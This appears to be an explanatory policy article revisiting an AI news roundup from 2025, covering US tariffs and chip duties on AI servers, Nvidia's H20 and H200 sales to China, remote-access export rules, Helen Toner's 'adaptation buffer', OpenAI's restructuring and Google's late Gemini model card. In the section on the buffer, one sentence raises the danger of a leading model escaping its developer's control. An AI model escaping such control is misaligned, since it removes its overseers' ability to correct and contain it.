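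The administration's best evidence is Nvidia's promise on 14 April to produce up to $500 billion of AI servers in the United States over four years. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, said in Fidelity's *Nvidia to produce AI servers worth up to $500 billion in US* that Nvidia would probably not have moved any production without Trump's pressure, though he thought the figure was "likely hyperbole". Server assembly is much quicker to move than chipmaking, so the pledge does little to answer Baker's point about time.

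Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst, predicted that the EU would "cut a deal" with Beijing to run DeepSeek and other Chinese AI and shut out American products. Mowshowitz thought the world was not on that path for now, but worried about what would happen after 90 days. The EU instead reached a trade framework with Washington in August 2025, and USTR now lists agreements, frameworks or joint statements with about twenty partners. This is evidence against the deal Thierer predicted, though a government can sign an agreement under pressure while its companies look for suppliers elsewhere.

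### The chip duty and the Supreme Court

The April exemption covered only the emergency tariffs. The administration was already preparing duties on chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that a Commerce Department inquiry finds to be a threat to national security. Commerce finished its inquiry into semiconductors on 22 December 2025, according to EY (2026), and Trump signed a proclamation on 14 January 2026.

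The resulting duty is 25 percent, but it is very narrow. It applies only to goods under the same three codes as before (8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30) whose performance falls within set limits, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

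Most American buyers do not have to pay the 25% tariff. The exempt uses listed in Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach* include US data centres, research, startups, repairs, the public sector and most consumer and industrial products. The tariff therefore applies mainly to chips that pass through the country on their way to buyers abroad. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), from the law firm White & Case, describes it the same way. If the $300,000 server in the earlier example contained H200s, its importer would owe $75,000 to send it on to a foreign customer and nothing to install it in Texas.

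On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency-powers law does not authorize tariffs. According to USTR's list of measures, Trump signed an order "Ending Certain Tariff Actions" the same day and proclaimed a temporary surcharge on imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 limits a surcharge to 15 percent and 150 days unless Congress extends it, so this one was due to end in July. USTR lists no later presidential action under Section 122.

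The ruling removed the legal basis for the whole April scheme, including the country rates and the 125 percent rate on China. It changed much less for AI servers, which had been exempt from those tariffs for ten months. The 25 percent chip duty survived because it rests on a different law.

The exemption for data centres is less secure. A review that could end it was due on 1 July 2026, but the government had not published it by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). In August, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed a report that officials might drop the exemption. On 2 September, Lutnick said that a broad semiconductor tariff was coming and that companies committed to American manufacturing would not have to pay it (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor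 Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

### Did the tariffs slow the build-out?

In April 2025 many observers worried more about funding than about server prices. Luria told Fortune (2025) that large technology companies would become less willing to overinvest in data centres, and that companies relying on risky debt might lose access to it. Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group expected the uncertainty to briefly freeze most AI data-centre investment. Patel and colleagues thought it could become the "single largest barrier to American AI supremacy".

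Patel and colleagues expected the direct costs to be small. Tariffs on cooling, generators and electrical equipment would raise the cost of building a data centre by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage, but would raise the total cost of owning and running its GPUs by less than 2 percent. The second figure is lower because the servers cost much more than the building. For example, if construction made up a quarter of the total cost and rose by 7 percent, the total would rise by 1.75 percent. They expected the cost of the optical modules that connect servers to rise much more, by 25 to 40 percent.

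Import figures show no lasting slowdown. The United States imported $61.76 billion of servers in 2024, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that imports of computer processing units reached $143.2 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. The two categories may not match exactly, and higher prices per server account for some of the rise, but the difference is too large for either to explain fully. A brief freeze in the spring of 2025 could still have happened without showing up in these totals.

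Hsiao adds that importers paid the chip duty on almost none of the $143.2 billion in machines. At 25 percent, the duty on the full amount would have come to $35.8 billion for six months. This is an upper bound, since some of the machines would have fallen outside the performance limits, but it gives an idea of what the exemption is worth to American AI companies.

These figures cannot measure the harm that the April tariffs would have done, because the government lifted them from AI hardware before they had much effect. Nor can the figures separate the effect of the remaining tariffs from that of the surge in demand for AI, which might have been even larger without the tariffs. Early orders also distorted the data. One Nvidia reseller told CRN that customers had placed orders within days of the announcement because they did not want to "gamble" on later prices.

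The tariffs may have pushed money into AI. The economics writer Joseph Politano argues in Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* that the government steers businesses and consumers towards AI by taxing nearly everything except computing. If AI disappoints, he warns, the country will have wasted tens of billions of dollars that other industries could have used better. On this view, rising data-centre investment is partly a result of the tariffs' harm to the rest of the economy.

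Discussing forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth, Mowshowitz wrote in the roundup that if a trade war wrecks the economy, people learn only that AI's effect was not large enough to make up for it. Similarly, the boom since then supports only the conclusion that the tariffs, with servers exempt, were not enough to stop it.

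## Chip sales to China and the rules on AI developers

By the time Mowshowitz published in April 2025, the US government had already reversed the decision on Nvidia's H20 chip that alarmed him. It had told Nvidia the day before that the company would need a licence to sell the chip in China. The US government changed its policy several more times, and by December 2026 it had licensed sales of a much stronger chip, but the Chinese government was blocking most of those chips from entering the country.

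### The dinner and the orders

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, on 4 April 2025. Guests paid $1 million each. According to the NPR story on Michigan Public, officials had worked on restrictions for months and could have imposed them within days, but the White House put them on hold after the dinner. One of NPR's two main sources said that before the White House did so, Nvidia had promised new investment in American AI data centres.

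That is weak evidence of a bargain. NPR could not establish whether Huang spoke to Trump that evening, and a third unnamed source blamed earlier delays partly on a staff shortage at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If there was a bargain, Mowshowitz thought its terms were absurd. He called the investments and the price of dinner "utter chump change" compared with $16 billion in chip sales.

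The $16 billion figure came from The Information, a technology news site. Hammond described it as "pending orders", while NPR said leading Chinese companies had bought that much in the first three months of 2025 to stockpile chips before a ban. The difference matters because a new rule could stop only chips Nvidia had not yet shipped. Tim Fist, another policy analyst quoted in the roundup, equated the sum with about 1.3 million chips, which implies a price of roughly $12,300 each. He added that each was about 20 percent faster at inference than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China.

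### Why a weak training chip can be fast at inference

Inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers, puts different demands on a chip than training does. Nvidia met the export limits by reducing the H20's computing power but gave it fast memory, as its published specifications show.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 trillion | 4.0 terabytes per second |
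| H100 | 989 trillion | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 4.8 terabytes per second |

During training, a chip processes many thousands of tokens together, so it does a lot of arithmetic for every parameter it reads from memory. The H100 can do this arithmetic almost seven times as fast as the H20. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip must read all the active parameters again for each one. The arithmetic units are then idle most of the time while the chip reads from memory.

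Suppose that a model's active parameters take up 40 gigabytes and that it serves a single user. The H20 can read them 100 times a second, which allows at most 100 tokens a second. The H100 can read them about 84 times a second. The H20 is therefore about 19 percent faster, close to Fist's 20 percent. Its advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can then use each parameter for several answers per reading. The advantage disappears while the model processes a long prompt, because that work is mostly arithmetic.

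Fist's larger point was that inference had become part of making better models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Writing those attempts is inference, and so is producing synthetic training data. Reasoning models also do better when they can write more before they answer.

Some buyers may also have used the H20 for ordinary training. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes one group's claim that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, was already running H20s at a site where it trained a large model, and that this probably broke the supercomputer limits then in force.

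### The argument about Huawei

Nvidia's main argument against a ban on chip sales to China is that it would hand the market to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Huawei would gain the revenue to improve its products, and Chinese developers would write their software for its chips instead of Nvidia's. Huang said in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and that export restrictions had strengthened Nvidia's Chinese competitors. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he repeated the argument to two House committees in December 2026 and warned against making "the same mistake we made with 5G". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them.

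The roundup cites Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware, who expected Huawei to produce more than a million Ascend 910C chips in 2025, each with about 80 percent of the H100's performance. That would equal about 800,000 H100s. The 1.3 million H20s on order equal only about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. Huawei's output would therefore have mattered far more to China than the H20 orders for training, though the orders were probably more useful for inference than everything Huawei would make that year.

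Heim expected Huawei to reach that number with stockpiled silicon from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung in South Korea. Those stockpiles would run out, so his estimate gives Nvidia's side only limited support, even though it suggests that China already had an alternative. Brundage called Huawei's supply one of the biggest failures of export control in the history of AI. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told NPR that China could not make enough chips for its own needs and was "critically reliant" on Nvidia's. In 2025, at least, a ban would have deprived China of computing power that Huawei could not have replaced quickly.

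### What Nvidia disclosed on 15 April

According to Nvidia's filing, the government told the company on 14 April that the licence requirement announced five days earlier would last indefinitely. It covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data) or a combination of the two. Both kinds of bandwidth made the H20 useful for inference, but the government said it was worried that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

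The government can grant licences, so a licence requirement is not quite a ban, but in April it was unclear whether any would be granted. The filing also does not explain the contradiction with NPR's story. Officials may have revived the plan within hours, or NPR's sources may not have known its current status. The policy could change so fast partly because a restriction, as Hammond had complained in the roundup, "literally just takes a letter from the BIS".

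### From the H20 to the H200

The administration signalled in July 2025 that it would license the H20 after all. Quartz noted that the announcement coincided with Huang's trip to Beijing, and that officials promised only a few licences. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the proceeds. Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) regarded the deal as a one-off that came out of the trade negotiations with China.

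In December 2025 Trump also approved sales of the H200, this time for a 25 percent share (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it matches the banned H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory than the H20. The approval was a much larger concession than the one Mowshowitz had called insane.

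BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). If all of these chips were H200s, they would have over four times the arithmetic capacity of 1.3 million H20s. But BIS had marked the entries in those records "Approved, not shipped", and Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

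The obstacle to sales was now Chinese approval. China admitted its first H200s in August 2026, for Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and reviewed each import separately. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That is less than a sixth of the $16 billion reported for the H20 in early 2025. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments. Other H200s were piling up in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

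China's conduct weakens Nvidia's argument. Huang had warned that American restrictions would give Huawei a protected market, but Beijing protected that market itself when Washington allowed sales. Nvidia could answer that the offer came too late, because Beijing had learned from years of restrictions not to depend on American suppliers. Either way, by 2026 permitting exports was no longer enough to keep Huawei from growing.

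Beijing objected to US chip restrictions while limiting chip imports itself. In June 2026 it criticised US guidance on overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, although lawyers cited in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said the document mostly clarified existing rules. In July it attacked a plan in Congress to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). These positions are consistent if China wants to decide for itself which foreign chips it buys.

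### The rules in December 2026

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, for example by renting time over the internet on one in Malaysia. BIS blocked much of this remote use with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16,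 or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a large cluster between buildings.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on. American companies operating in those countries can qualify for an exception.

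The US government still licenses H200 sales to China case by case, but a measure in the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Congress has not yet passed the bill.

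Enforcement is a separate problem. Stanciuc relays a report by The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 exports quickly, sometimes over the objections of other departments. Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reports that House members questioned Huang for 12 hours on 1 December and came away frustrated. The committees are investigating whether buyers diverted Nvidia chips to China, but nobody has yet established that they did.

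### Helen Toner's adaptation buffer

The November rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including an export control on the weights of certain AI models. The Biden administration had issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. Chip controls can slow a rival developer, but they can't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

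In the roundup, Mowshowitz discussed an argument about this problem by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. Toner expected dangerous abilities to spread eventually whatever governments did, because the cost of reproducing a given ability keeps falling. She called the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer", and wanted governments and companies to use it to prepare.

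If a new model could find serious flaws in common software, for example, its developer could give it to the people who maintain that software before others had anything similar. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, companies that sell synthetic DNA could use the time to improve how they screen orders. The approach suits some threats much better than others, because defenders have to finish before the ability spreads. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, but hospitals and power companies may keep running the old version for years.

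Mowshowitz agreed that nobody can keep a given level of ability from spreading forever, and thought a lead would let people harden their defences somewhat. But he expected reliance on the buffer to become "increasingly perilous" as models improved. He also pointed out that a buffer of useful length requires serious efforts to slow the spread, so Toner's policy was closer to nonproliferation than it sounded. His most basic objection was that the buffer deals with misuse by people but not with a leading model escaping its developer's control, a danger that exists before anyone else has a copy.

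David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argued more simply that the surest way to avoid spreading a dangerous model is not to build it. Mowshowitz agreed that this is much easier than containing a model that exists. The point is hard to dispute for a single model, but as a policy it works only if every capable developer holds back. If one does not, the others still need Toner's defences. The two approaches are complementary, since delaying the first dangerous model also gives defenders more time.

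Using its index of many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The leading Chinese models were nearly all open-weight and the leading American ones closed, so this is also a fair estimate of the lag between open and closed models. It suggests a buffer of about seven months, which is enough time to repair a great deal of software but not to develop and stockpile a vaccine. Outside defenders may get less time, because the buffer starts when a developer first has the ability, which can be well before it tells anyone. But the buffer may be longer for difficult attacks, because a model that matches another on benchmarks may still be worse at them.

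### AB 501 and OpenAI's restructuring

Mowshowitz reported in the same issue that California legislators had replaced the text of AB 501, a bill meant to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, with text "entirely about aircraft liens" (creditors' claims on aircraft). He called this "dirty pool", though he had hesitated to support the original bill because it seemed to single out one company for punishment. He wanted officials to stop the conversion under existing law, at least until OpenAI offered its nonprofit parent a fair deal. He argued that under the plan at the time, the nonprofit would give up control of OpenAI and most of its future profits for a fraction of their value.

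The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, already had the power to intervene. In May 2025, after discussions with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring, completed on 28 October 2025, turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received the right to appoint the company's board and about 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the rest.

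The outcome was better for the nonprofit than the plan Mowshowitz attacked, and it came through the kind of legal process he preferred, but it did not fully answer his objection about price. The old structure capped investors' returns and reserved everything above the cap for the nonprofit. The new one has no cap, so if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders hoped, the nonprofit will have given up most of that wealth. The nonprofit's control of the company also depends on how independently its directors act, since most of them sit on both boards.

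### The missing Gemini model card

In the spring of 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to all users without publishing a model card. Mowshowitz objected in "AI #111," writing "good lord you owe us a model card." He quoted Thomas Woodside, who wrote that Google's justification was the word "experimental" in the model's name. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, replied that the label did not change whether the model posed risks.

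Google published a model card about a week after the roundup, some three weeks after the model's first release. Critics complained that the short card gave too little detail about dangerous abilities for outsiders to judge Google's tests. Google had broken no American law, because publication was voluntary.

California changed that with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report no later than the day they deploy a new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain what part outside evaluators played. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

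The law does not exempt models that their developers call experimental. It does exclude access that a developer grants mainly to build or evaluate a model, but Google could hardly have described a free release to every Gemini user that way. Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would have met the computing threshold is uncertain, since Google has not disclosed how much computation it used. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, but does not require them to publish all of it.
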